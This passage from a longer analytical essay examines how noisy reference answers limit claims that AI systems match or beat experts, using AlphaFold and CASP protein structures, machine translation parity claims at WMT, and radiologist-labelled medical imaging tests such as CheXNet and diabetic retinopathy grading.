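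The errors also varied greatly within a protein. AlphaFold gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100. For residues scoring above 90, the median error was 0.6 Å, compared with 0.3 Å between matching crystal structures, and 10% were still off by more than 2 Å. For residues scoring below 70, the median error was 3.5 Å. Only 36% of the residues in human proteins score above 90, so a claim of experimental accuracy that holds for them doesn't extend to the other 64%.

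### Comparing the prediction with the measurements

If an AlphaFold prediction differs from the deposited model, the difference alone doesn't show which is wrong. Some researchers have argued that AlphaFold may be more accurate than such comparisons suggest, because deposited models are unreliable where the density map is unclear. Terwilliger and colleagues tested this by comparing both the predictions and the deposited models with the density maps.

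They used 102 good-quality maps, calculated by starting from AlphaFold predictions and repeatedly rebuilding the models to fit the X-ray data, without using the deposited models. Any bias left in the maps should therefore favour AlphaFold. They then calculated how well the density expected from each structure correlated with the map. The average correlation was 0.86 for the deposited models and 0.56 for the predictions. Removing the distortions from the predictions raised their average only to 0.67.

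The deposited models had an advantage because researchers had built them to fit the same X-ray data, while AlphaFold had only the sequence. This explains why the deposited models did better, but the predictions' errors were still real. In one protein, AlphaFold predicted with high confidence positions for six consecutive residues that were well outside the electron density, while the deposited model followed the density closely.

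In another protein, AlphaFold and the deposited model disagreed about two residues where the density map was faint and broken, probably because the chain takes several positions there. The prediction could be one of those positions, though not the most common one. The difference would lower AlphaFold's GDT_TS, but the map doesn't show whether the prediction is wrong.

The side chains show roughly how common such cases are. Of the 20% that differed from the deposited model, about a third clearly conflicted with the map. For the other two thirds, the data could not confidently rule out AlphaFold's version. Terwilliger and colleagues conclude that between 7% and 20% of the side chains are wrong. Comparison with the deposited models alone would have given 20%, with no way to tell how much of that was due to the reference. Some of the errors were in the parts that matter most to biologists. Of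 733 residues that the original publications had discussed by name, 7% clearly conflicted with the data.

Checking a prediction against the map removes mistakes researchers made when fitting atoms into it, but not noise in the X-ray measurements, errors in the reconstructed phases or the effects of packing molecules into a crystal. The map is also a calculated result, and AlphaFold now often contributes to it. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that AlphaFold's predictions have supplied the missing phases even where every starting model from the PDB had failed. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* describes a program that alternates between prediction and rebuilding until it produces both a map and a model. This saves crystallographers a lot of work, but it makes some new references less independent of the system they might later test. The measured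 intensities of the scattered X-rays remain independent, so a careful check should use them.

### When the prediction fits the data better

The strongest case that AlphaFold has beaten an experiment involves protein structures determined by NMR. Of its five CASP14 predictions that scored below 70, three were for parts of larger complexes, which it was not designed to predict, and two were for proteins whose reference structures came from NMR. Fowler and Williamson point out that most NMR structures are of small single proteins, which should be easy to predict. They suggest that NMR structures may often be poor, in which case AlphaFold's predictions were right and the reference structures were wrong. Alternatively, AlphaFold may be worse at predicting proteins in solution because it was trained on structures from crystals, which researchers usually keep very cold.

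The NMR data can help to decide between the predicted and experimental structures. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*, examined three proteins that had both an NMR structure and the underlying data available. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* reports that, for two of the three, AlphaFold's model fitted the data at least as well as the structure the experimenters had built from those data. A fourth prediction, of a membrane protein called MipA, also fitted its NMR data very well.

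AlphaFold's predicted structure can fit NMR data better than the structure researchers worked out from those data, even though AlphaFold never saw them. NMR data are often sparse, and many shapes can satisfy the same list of distances. AlphaFold learned how proteins tend to fold from a huge number of other structures, and this knowledge can fill the gaps. Random mistakes in those structures would also tend to cancel out in training, as they did for Microsoft's speech recogniser.

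Huang and colleagues used AlphaFold's model of one protein, known in the contest as T1029, to guide a new analysis of the original NMR data, which produced a revised structure. Because the prediction guided the revision, agreement between the two proves little. But the revised structure also did better than the original on other quality checks, including one based on the directions in which chemical bonds point. If the revised structure is more accurate, predictions scored against the original lost points where the original was wrong.

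For the third protein, T1027, whose NMR data show extensive movement, the experimenters' structure fitted the data better than AlphaFold's did. Four proteins are too few to say how often predictions beat NMR structures, though *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* cites two other studies that support the general finding. In *Blind Assessment of Monomeric AlphaFold2 Protein Structure Models with Experimental NMR Data*, Li, Spaman and colleagues (2023) report that earlier comparisons found both close matches and clear differences. They also note that AlphaFold 2 was trained on crystal and cryo-EM structures. It therefore could not have learned the habits of NMR researchers, which makes its good fit to their data more convincing.

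A prediction can thus be more accurate than the structure it is scored against. To show this for a particular protein, researchers still need measurements of it that are detailed enough to tell the two structures apart.

### One structure for a moving protein

Better instruments would not solve the problem T1027 raises, because proteins bend and vibrate, and some switch between quite different shapes. Temperature, the surrounding solution and other molecules affect which shapes a protein takes.

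Suppose a protein is open 60% of the time and closed 40% of the time, and crystallographers happen to capture the closed shape. A program that predicts the open shape scores poorly, even though that shape is more common. The protein is ambiguous in the same way as a photograph that shows a cat and a dog but has only one label. Averaging the two shapes would be worse, because the protein may never take the shape halfway between them.

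According to *NMR Spectroscopy for the Validation of AlphaFold2 Structures*, AlphaFold 2 cannot model proteins with several stable structures or movement in solution. In 2024, CASP16 tested how well groups could model multiple states, using ten sets of molecules, most of which had experimental structures in two or three states. For five of the sets, some groups produced reasonably accurate models of both reference states, according to *Modeling Alternative Conformational States in CASP16*.

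For other moving proteins, no laboratory has a detailed structure of each state. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein Structure Prediction* (2026) describes a different way to score predictions for these proteins. Predictors submit a set of structures. Assessors calculate what an instrument would measure if the protein moved among them, then compare the result with the actual measurements. Assessors therefore don't have to choose one structure as the right answer. But very different sets can produce the same average signal, so a good match would not prove that a set is correct.

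### Where predictions still fall far short

After 2020, predictions of single proteins improved only slightly. The most successful groups at CASP15 in 2022 had built on AlphaFold, and their gains were modest. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, said that accuracy was already so high that it was hard to get much better, as Newslanes' *After AlphaFold* (2022) reports. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that predictors at CASP16 missed none of the overall folds. It calls fold prediction for single domains, the parts of a protein that fold on their own, "nearly solved".

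In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) counted how often the best prediction of a single protein came within 1 Å of the experimental backbone, and found no increase in this share over the three latest contests they had analysed. They consider this consistent with predictions having reached the experimental limit.

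If two good crystal structures typically differ by 0.6 Å, a perfect model should come within 1 Å of most of them. The experimental limit can therefore explain the plateau only if the best predictions are already that close for nearly every well-measured protein, or if many of the references are less precise than good crystal structures. Otherwise, the programs themselves may have stopped improving. Most of the leading groups relied on versions of AlphaFold, so they could have shared its weaknesses.

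Experimental error is a much less likely explanation for the poor results on harder tasks, such as predicting protein complexes, which consist of several molecules that fit together. These predictions improved enormously in 2022, but in 2024 even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*. CASP calls immune-system complexes, such as an antibody attached to its target, a major failure area for current methods.

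*Ligands* are molecules that attach to a protein, as many drugs do. In 2024, predictions of how they attach were often less accurate than experiments. Five drug companies have since used 20,167 of their confidential structures to retrain OpenFold3, an open counterpart of DeepMind's newer AlphaFold 3. Inc. Russia reports that the retrained version made highly accurate predictions for more than half of 1,056 test structures, compared with about a third for the original. The work has not been peer reviewed, and outsiders cannot freely test the model. But if more training data can raise the score that much, errors in the reference structures were not what limited the original's score.

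Predictors did worst on RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA. In CASP16 and a later public competition, deep learning, the approach behind AlphaFold, was usually no better than older methods on RNA and DNA. Both approaches failed badly when they had no related structure to copy from.

The organisers now concentrate on these weaknesses. When they asked laboratories for proteins for CASP17, in 2026, they suggested as a rule of thumb that a protein is probably too easy if AlphaFold 3 can already produce a high-quality model of it. Choosing harder proteins keeps the contest informative, but scores from different years are not directly comparable, because a program could improve between two contests and still score lower if the second used harder proteins.

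In the first news of CASP17, Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had come first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's program, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction systems in parallel and selects the most promising structure. These rankings only compare teams with one another. To find out whether predictions of immune complexes have come closer to experimental accuracy, researchers will need the distances between the predicted and measured structures, and an estimate of how far two experiments on the same complex would differ.

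## How can translation be judged once systems rival professional translators?

A paragraph can have hundreds of acceptable translations, and two good translators will almost never write the same one. Nearly every item in a translation test therefore has more than one correct answer, so researchers can't find the noise ceiling by counting wrong reference answers.

For more than twenty years, researchers have scored translation systems by comparing their output with a human translation, usually just one. Suppose the source is the French sentence "Il pleuvait des cordes, alors nous sommes restés à la maison", which begins with an idiom for heavy rain. A hurried translator writes "It was raining ropes, so we stayed at home", and this becomes the reference. One system writes "It was pouring, so we stayed in", and another writes "It was raining ropes, so we stayed home".

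The best-known score, BLEU, dates from 2002. It measures the share of the system's words, and of its sequences of two, three and four words, that also appear in the reference. It multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root, and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference. All eight words of the "ropes" version are in the reference, as are four of its five four-word sequences, and it scores 77 out of 100. The better translation shares five of its seven words but no four-word sequence, so it scores zero. Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, where a total of zero is rare, but a system still scores higher when it makes the same choices as the translator, including bad ones.

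Newer metrics compare meanings instead of words. COMET, from 2020, is a neural network trained to predict the ratings people gave earlier translations. It can recognise that "stayed in" and "stayed at home" mean the same thing. But it still compares "pouring" with a reference about ropes, and it has learned the preferences of the people who supplied the ratings.

Collecting more references helps less than it does in speech recognition, because a second translation covers only a few more acceptable versions. Freitag and colleagues (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, collected a second translation of an English–German test and also asked linguists to reword the existing translations. Scores against the reworded references agreed better with human ratings, but giving BLEU several references did not improve agreement for the best systems. Translators tend to follow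 the structure of the source, so an ordinary second reference often resembles the first, and both favour systems that translate literally.

### The first claim of human parity

Other researchers avoid references by asking people to rate translations directly. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan et al., 2018), a Microsoft paper, used such ratings to make the first prominent claim that a machine had matched human translators. It defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations of the same test set. Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and rated from 0 to 100 how well the translation conveyed the meaning. The best version of Microsoft's system met the definition. Hassan and colleagues stressed that this made its translations indistinguishable from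 the human ones, not better.

Their definition makes parity easier to reach when the test is worse. If the raters had chosen numbers at random, every system would have been at parity with every translator. A finding of no significant difference can mean that the translations were equally good, or that the ratings were too few or too careless to tell them apart.

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) repeated the comparison with professional translators, who saw a human and a machine translation of the same text and chose the better one. They preferred the human translation more strongly when they read whole documents than when they read single sentences. Chinese, for example, often leaves out the subject of a sentence, so a system may have to guess between "he" and "she". A rater who sees only that sentence can't tell whether the guess is right,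 but a reader of the whole article notices when the pronoun for the same person changes.

Toral and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that about half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English. Such text, known as *translationese*, tends to be simpler and to keep the structure of the original language, which makes it easier to translate back. Microsoft's system had received higher scores on this half. On the sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations were significantly better, both in a new evaluation by Toral and colleagues and in the ratings Microsoft had already collected. Removing the translated half of the test was therefore enough to overturn the claim.

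Toral and colleagues also compared types of raters. Professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and they saw a larger gap between the human and machine translations. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), by several of the same critics, adds the quality of the human translations to the earlier concerns about the choice of raters and the use of context. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has compared systems on new texts every year since 2006. In 2018, an English–Czech system significantly outperformed the human reference there. The organisers warned against reading this as parity, and their raters had reported badly formed reference translations.

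In 2019, the WMT results led to claims of parity or better in three translation directions. For German to English, raters judged each translation against a human reference, so the human translation compared with the systems had to be a second one. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) points out that this second translation may have lost points for differing from the reference, just as a good system would. After a new evaluation with more context and better-qualified raters, Toral rejected all the claims except parity from English to German. That claim survived stricter conditions, so the earlier reversals were not simply due to professionals always preferring human work.

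### Marking errors instead of giving a grade

*Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM) bases a translation's score on specific errors, which a rater who simply gives it 78 out of 100 doesn't have to identify. A professional translator marks each faulty passage, without needing a reference translation, and records the type of error, such as a mistranslation or a grammatical mistake, and whether it is major or minor. The scoring formula in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag et al., 2021) gives one penalty point for a minor error, five for a major error, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error and 25 for an unintelligible passage. "It was raining ropes" would probably receive five penalty points and "It was pouring" none.

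Freitag and colleagues had professional translators, who could see whole documents, use MQM to rate the leading WMT 2020 systems for English to German and Chinese to English. Their ranking differed substantially from the one based on WMT's crowd ratings. The professionals ranked the human translations first by a large margin, while the crowd had not clearly separated them from the best systems. Some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did.

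MQM is more credible here because a second expert can check each marked error, but it is slow and expensive. WMT therefore introduced *Error Span Annotation* (ESA) in 2024, when its human evaluation covered 11 language pairs. Annotators mark errors as major or minor without classifying them by type, then score the passage from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first should make the score less arbitrary.

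### Human translations at WMT

In 2025, WMT used ESA for most language pairs and MQM for two, as Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Every source text was originally written in the source language, annotators worked with paragraphs in context, and a program selected the harder news articles, social media posts and video clips. This design answers most of the objections to the 2018 claim.

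Human translations were available for 15 of the 16 language pairs, and ranked first or tied for first in six. The table groups the pairs by type of rater. The last column gives the range of ranks the human translation could hold, allowing for differences that were not statistically significant. MQM scores are penalties, so scores closer to zero are better.

| Language pair | Human translation | Best system | Place of the human translation |
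|---|---|---|---|
| **Rated by professional translators or linguists** | | | |
| English–Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 1 |
| English–Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 1 |
| English–Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 1 |
| Japanese–Chinese (MQM) | −3.5 | −4.4 | 1 |
| English–Korean (MQM) | −1.9 | −2.5 | 1–3 |
| English–Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 11–13 |
| **Rated by other bilingual annotators** | | | |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | 1 |
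| English–Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 2 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 2–3 |
| English–Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 3–4 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | 4–6 |
| English–Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 5–8 |
| English–Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 6 |
| Czech–German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 9–12 |
| English–Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 9–11 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system in 12 of the 15 language pairs, including eight of the nine in which human translators did worse than the best system. Its lead over them in those eight pairs is therefore unlikely to come from picking a different system for each pair that happened to rank first by chance.

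Human translations came first in five of the six language pairs rated by professional translators or linguists, but in only one of the other nine. The paper describes its annotators as professionals, but it lists those for six of those nine pairs as high-performing bilingual workers on the crowd platform Toloka. A group at Charles University that included researchers and students rated the other three pairs, which were translated from or into Czech.

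The pattern fits what Toral and colleagues found in 2018, but it doesn't prove that professional raters would have reversed the other results, because the two groups rated different languages and different agencies supplied the human translations. Systems may also be weaker in Icelandic and Estonian than in Russian. English to Chinese is a clear exception to the pattern. Microsoft supplied experienced annotators for both Chinese and Japanese, but the human translation ranked first in Japanese and about twelfth in Chinese. Having professionals rate the English–Russian translations again would show how much the choice of raters matters.

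Some of the ratings look unreliable for other reasons. One person rated all the translations from English to Czech, and one rated all those from Czech to German, so agreement between annotators cannot be checked for either pair. The Ukrainian annotators spent about 0.3 seconds per source word on English texts, barely enough to read the source once, let alone compare a translation with it. The correlation between annotators who rated the same passages was only 0.23 for English–Chinese and 0.28 for English–Japanese. Averaging over thousands of ratings can still give a stable ranking, but it does not remove a preference the annotators share, such as one for literal translations.

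The Maasai result shows that ranking above a human translation can mean little. Gemini did so, but both scored below 10 out of 100, and Kocmi and colleagues call the translations largely unusable. Either the human translation was very poor or the raters were judging something other than its quality.

### How good were the human translators?

Several agencies produced the human translations because each language pair had a different sponsor. Kocmi and colleagues caution that these translations may contain errors and were not necessarily edited as carefully as a published novel or a sworn legal translation. Two automatic judges gave their lowest average score to the Russian human translation, which human raters also scored poorly. This suggests that the Russian translators did poor work, although automatic judges can favor the same kinds of translation as human raters.

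Scores from one of those judges, a language model called Command A, also show the weakness of automatic checks. Command A scored the Icelandic human translation 15 points lower than the other judge, GPT-4.1, did, but experienced Icelandic translators rated the same translation well above every system's. Command A's developers had not optimised it for Icelandic, so its score was probably wrong.

A translation researcher checked the official Serbian ratings by marking 40 of the documents again. The original annotators had left some non-existent words unmarked and had marked some correct passages as errors. They had also penalised systems heavily but inconsistently for using the Latin alphabet instead of the required Cyrillic. In the new ratings, the human translation scored about the same as GPT-4.1 and Shy-hunyuan-MT, which had both beaten it in the official results. Gemini was still clearly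 better than the human translation.

The researcher also marked passages that departed from the source's wording but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. These made up about 4.2% of the words in the human translation and 3.5% in Gemini's. GemTrans, a middling system, had the most, at 5.7%, but it also made many grammatical errors. When the researcher gave credit for these passages and subtracted errors, the human translation came third, behind Gemini and Shy-hunyuan-MT. This is one person's judgement of 40 documents, but it supports Gemini's lead in Serbian better than the official ratings do.

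Error marking may miss qualities that distinguish a good translator. The best systems scored highest on fiction in most of the languages tested, including 98.4 out of 100 in Japanese. Kocmi and colleagues offer two explanations: they had too few stories to select the difficult ones, and annotators looking for errors may give a high score to a correct translation that has lost the author's voice. If the second is right, a system's prose could improve greatly without raising its score.

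### A system that pleased the metrics

WMT 2025 also ranked all the systems automatically, mainly by combining COMET-like metrics with language models acting as judges. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later rated, but the human raters put it first or tied for first in only two. Its developers had trained it to raise its scores on two automatic metrics, and WMT's automatic ranking included metrics closely related to both.

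The gap was largest in Egyptian Arabic, where automatic metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first but human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, instead of the Egyptian Arabic the task required. Automatic metrics often don't take the requested language or variety as an input, so they can give high scores to fluent text in the wrong one. Some of the system's apparent lead was therefore not real. It was still a strong translator, and people rated it the best of the smaller open systems in ten language pairs.

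WMT also used the automatic ranking to choose which systems people would rate, so a good system that the metrics scored poorly could have been excluded before anyone saw its translations. For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have people judge every submitted system. Kocmi's (2026) announcement, *WMT26 General MT shared task*, described a new contrastive protocol. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) proposes such a method, in which an annotator evaluates several translations of a text at once. One annotator may give a decent translation 70 and another 90, but this difference in strictness matters less when each of them sees all the competing versions.

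WMT 2026 also included human translations, some written from scratch and others made by correcting a machine's output (*post-editing*). In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an automatic judge that used no reference translations ranked both kinds alongside the systems. The post-edited translations had an average rank of 1.3, the best of all entries, while those written from scratch averaged 13.3. The two averages cover partly different language pairs, so the gap is approximate.

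The post-edited translations may really have been better, since the editors started from a strong draft. Alternatively, the automatic judge may give higher scores to text that stays close to the source, as machine output usually does, and lower scores to the freer choices of someone translating from scratch. The paper on FACET leaves this question to the human evaluation. In either case, "human level" depends heavily on whether the translator had a machine's help. A system that beats the from-scratch translations may still produce worse translations than a professional who edits machine output.

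### Do metrics now judge better than people?

Automatic metrics have improved along with the systems. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) compares the metrics with human annotators on seven WMT test sets from 2020 to 2024, in which several people had independently rated the same translations. It uses one set of MQM ratings as the reference and scores the other annotators and the metrics in the same way, by how well they agree with it.

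WMT divides its texts among many raters, so one complete set of ratings combines the work of several people. If the same person had contributed to both the reference ratings and a competing set, the two would have agreed more than independent raters do. Proietti and colleagues therefore kept only the passages for which they could divide the raters into groups with no members in common, which left between 145 and 1,065 passages per test set.

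They measured whether an annotator or metric ranked whole translation systems in the same order as the reference. They also measured whether it ranked different translations of the same passage in the same order as the reference, including ties. The table gives the second measure, in percent, for people who also used MQM and for a leading metric.

| Test set | Other MQM annotators | Leading automatic metric |
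|---|---|---|
| 2020, English–German | 58.9, 56.8 | 51.7 |
| 2020, Chinese–English | 55.7, 52.8 | 50.6 |
| 2022, English–German | 61.1, 55.6 | 59.3 |
| 2022, English–Chinese | 47.6, 47.1 | 48.4 |
| 2023, English–German | 58.4, 57.7, 46.7 | 62.5 |
| 2023, Chinese–English | 52.9, 51.7 | 54.6 |

The annotators were clearly ahead only in 2020. In the seventh set, English–Spanish from 2024, the only other human ratings used ESA. They agreed with the MQM reference 63.8% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the leading metric. The annotators did better at ranking whole systems, where they often shared the top places with metrics. The general result held when Proietti and colleagues used a different set of human ratings as the reference.

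The change after 2020 may not mean that metrics overtook people in those years. Proietti and colleagues excluded any metric trained on the test set in question. Developers often train metrics on older WMT ratings, so this rule may have removed the strongest modern metrics from the 2020 comparison.

Proietti and colleagues don't conclude that metrics have reached human parity. They point out that the passage-level measure favours judges who give finely graded scores, as metrics do, over people who count errors or choose round numbers. Some of the human ratings may also have been poor. In the 2023 English–German set, which had only 145 passages, most of the human annotators tied for second place in ranking whole systems with BLEU, a metric that counts words shared with a reference translation. If professionals do no better than BLEU on a test, the test is probably too small or too noisy to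 measure either well.

The translations may also have been too similar. One program in the comparison scored translations only for fluency, without using the source text. On the English–Spanish set, it ranked systems as well as the human ESA annotators did, and ranked individual passages better. It couldn't have detected a fluent translation that said the opposite of the original. Since it still did well, either the set must have contained few such errors or the annotators and the reference raters must have missed them. Other researchers have found that metrics are poor at detecting wrong numbers, wrong genders and words translated in the wrong sense.

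A metric can also agree with the reference ratings because it has learned the habits of the people who gave them. Proietti and colleagues cite a metric that reached exceptionally high agreement after its developers deliberately fitted it to the individual raters. A metric may also score higher than people just by being more consistent, as the model did in Richie and colleagues' simulation. A metric that outscores a professional on this test may be a better judge of translation or a better predictor of a particular group of judges, and its agreement score doesn't show which.

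### What would make "better than a professional" testable?

Researchers should decide in advance how large a difference in quality would matter. Suppose they choose two points on a 100-point scale. They can then claim parity if the whole confidence interval for the system's score minus the translator's lies within two points of zero, and superiority if the whole interval is above zero. Noisy ratings widen the interval, so a careless evaluation would no longer make parity easier to claim.

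Evaluators also need several professionals to translate the same texts. With only one translation per language pair, a system can beat a tired translator or a cheap agency, much as early image classifiers beat one man's score on ImageNet. If translators' average scores have a standard deviation of four points, a system's three-point lead over one translator is weak evidence that it is better than the profession as a whole. With ten translators, the standard error from differences between translators falls to about 1.3 points. Evaluators should report how much time and money the translators had, whether a second person checked their work, and whether they edited machine output.

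Researchers should test systems on whole documents that were originally written in the source language and are too new to be in the systems' training data. Professional translators should rate the competing versions side by side without knowing which are human, and several should rate each text, so that researchers can measure disagreement. Researchers should not decide whether a system has passed by using any metric that was used to train or select it.

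Even then, the result depends on how many mistakes the raters notice. WMT dropped its quality checks in 2025 because they were expensive and unreliable, and gave all annotators for a language the same task instead. This shows whether annotators agree, but not whether they all overlook the same errors. Researchers could check this by planting realistic mistakes in some translations, such as a changed number or a missing "not", and counting how many the raters find. If raters miss half of the planted errors, the evaluation can't show that a system makes slightly fewer mistakes than a professional. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, by Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025), concludes that better protocols are not enough without skilled linguists to apply them.

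## Who supplies the right answer when an AI is said to beat radiologists?

A patient either has cancer or doesn't, whatever any doctor thinks, and tests of medical AI could use that fact as the right answer. Many instead use the opinions of radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, and also use radiologists as the human baseline.

The term "ground truth" comes from remote sensing, where researchers have used it since the 1960s. One definition in *Position* (2026) is information measured directly at ground level, rather than interpreted from data collected far away. A biopsy, in which a doctor removes a little tissue for examination under a microscope, is roughly this kind of ground truth for a breast X-ray. A second doctor's opinion of the same X-ray is another interpretation of the image.

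The table ranks the usual references from weakest to strongest.

| Reference | Where it comes from | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from written reports | A program searches old radiology reports for the names of diseases | The program's misreadings and the original doctor's mistakes |
| One reader | A doctor labels each scan for the test | That doctor's mistakes and habits |
| Majority of readers | Several doctors label each scan independently, and the most common answer wins | Mistakes that most of them make |
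| Adjudicated panel | Doctors discuss their disagreements until they reach a consensus | Mistakes that they all make |
| Outcome | Biopsy results and diseases that appear later | Patients nobody tested, and diseases that began after the scan |

The order is only a rough guide. The doctor who wrote a report may have known the patient's symptoms, while a panel labels isolated images without knowing them. Biopsies also need interpretation, and pathologists sometimes disagree.

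*Sensitivity* is the share of ill patients whom a reader flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy patients whom the reader clears. If ten of 1,000 women have cancer and a radiologist flags eight of them along with 20 healthy women, her sensitivity is 80% and her specificity is 98%. She could raise her sensitivity by flagging more women, but her specificity would usually fall. Researchers therefore often report the AUC, which is the chance that a system ranks a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one.

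The formula for Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two radiologists look at 100 X-rays and each flags ten, with five flagged by both. They agree on 90. But two people who each flagged ten at random would agree on an average of 82, so kappa is only 0.08/0.18, or 0.44.

Doctors often disagree when they read the same medical images. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) cites kappas, which measure agreement beyond chance, of 0.40 to 0.65 between people who grade eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. For pneumonia on chest X-rays, the scores that Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) published for four Stanford radiologists imply an average F1 of about 0.37 between any two of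 them. If two radiologists with that F1 each flagged 100 X-rays, they would have only 37 in common. F1 and kappa are different scales, so these figures don't show which disease is harder to recognise.

### How a better AI can lose to a panel

Suppose three radiologists each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 85% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right 61.4% of the time and exactly two are right 32.5% of the time, so their majority vote is right 93.9% of the time. Suppose researchers then use this majority vote to grade an AI that is right 90% of the time.

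| | True accuracy | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the panel | 85% | 87.3% |
| Equally good radiologist outside the panel | 85% | 80.7% |
| AI | 90% | 85.1% |

The AI is five points more accurate than either radiologist, but it appears 2.2 points worse than the panel member and 4.4 points better than the outsider. The panel member has an advantage because his vote helps decide the reference, so he disagrees with the majority only when both his colleagues contradict him. An AI would have to be right 92.4% of the time to match him. Researchers can therefore report that AI beats radiologists or falls short of them, depending on which radiologist they choose for the comparison.

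Real doctors make some of the same mistakes, so their majority would be right less often than in this example. Researchers can remove the panel member's advantage by comparing each doctor's answers only with the other doctors' answers, or they can use statistical methods that estimate everyone's accuracy without treating anyone's answers as the reference.

### CheXNet and four radiologists

In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar and colleagues reported that their program detected pneumonia "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". They trained it on ChestX-ray14, a set of 112,120 X-rays whose labels another group had extracted automatically from radiology reports. They treated X-rays labelled "pneumonia" as positive examples and all others as negative. If a report mentioned only "consolidation", meaning that something had filled part of the lung, the X-ray could count as negative even though the patient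 had pneumonia.

For the test, Rajpurkar and colleagues used a stronger reference. The four radiologists, who had between 4 and 28 years of experience, independently labelled 420 X-rays from patients not in the training data. The researchers compared each radiologist's labels, and CheXNet's, with each of the other four sets and averaged the resulting F1 scores. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, although the best of them scored 0.442. The 95% confidence interval for CheXNet's lead over the average ran from 0.005 to 0.084, only just excluding zero.

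This design gave no radiologist credit for agreeing with a majority that included his own vote, but it measured only how much the readers agreed with one another. Each radiologist's score combined three comparisons with colleagues and one with CheXNet. F1 between two readers is the same whichever serves as the reference, so we can calculate the radiologists' average agreement with one another from the published scores. It is the 0.37 given above. CheXNet therefore agreed with the radiologists more than they agreed with each other. The model in Richie and colleagues' simulation did the same simply by being consistent. CheXNet may have been more accurate than the average radiologist, but the test didn't establish which patients had pneumonia.

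The conditions also differed from a hospital's. Neither the radiologists nor the program had the patient's history or a view from the side, which Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledge is required for up to 15% of accurate diagnoses. Doctors may call a shadow pneumonia if the patient has a fever and a cough, but use a vaguer word such as "infiltration" for the same shadow if they know nothing about the patient. Many of the X-rays were therefore probably ambiguous, and each reader's score depended partly on when they chose to use the word "pneumonia".

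### What discussion changed

Krause and colleagues at Google tested how much the reference matters by scoring the same models against two versions of it. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 photographs of the eye on a five-step scale from no retinopathy to the most advanced form, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

The specialists' majority vote missed 25 of the 210 cases of moderate or worse disease in the consensus, or 11.9%. It did much worse on mild disease, grading 58 of 125 cases as healthy. The only visible sign of mild retinopathy can be microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are easy to overlook or confuse with dust on the camera lens. When three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, missed microaneurysms accounted for 36% of the differences between their majority vote and the consensus.

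The table gives the AUC of three models for detecting moderate or worse disease.

| Reference | Original model | Original model with sharper images | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the specialists | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Consensus after discussion | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The last round of changes seems to add only 0.008 when measured against the majority vote, but 0.026 against the consensus. A team with only the majority vote might have concluded that those changes were hardly worth making. The difference is larger when the models also have to detect mild disease. Sharper images then raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus, but by only about 0.01 against the majority. The weaker reference hid most of the improvement, probably because a model that detected a microaneurysm was often marked wrong where the majority had missed it.

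Krause and colleagues had also used 3,737 other adjudicated photographs to make choices about the final model, so it may have learned some of the specialists' conventions. For example, the written scale doesn't define exactly how many haemorrhages separate moderate from severe disease, and the specialists agreed on more precise definitions during their discussions. But these conventions are less likely to explain the gain from sharper images, which gave the model more detail. A microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less in the original images and nearly seven in the sharper ones.

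The specialists discussed only the photographs they disagreed on, so any sign of disease that all three missed was also missing from their consensus. ReaL has the same weakness on ImageNet photographs for which every model predicted the original label.

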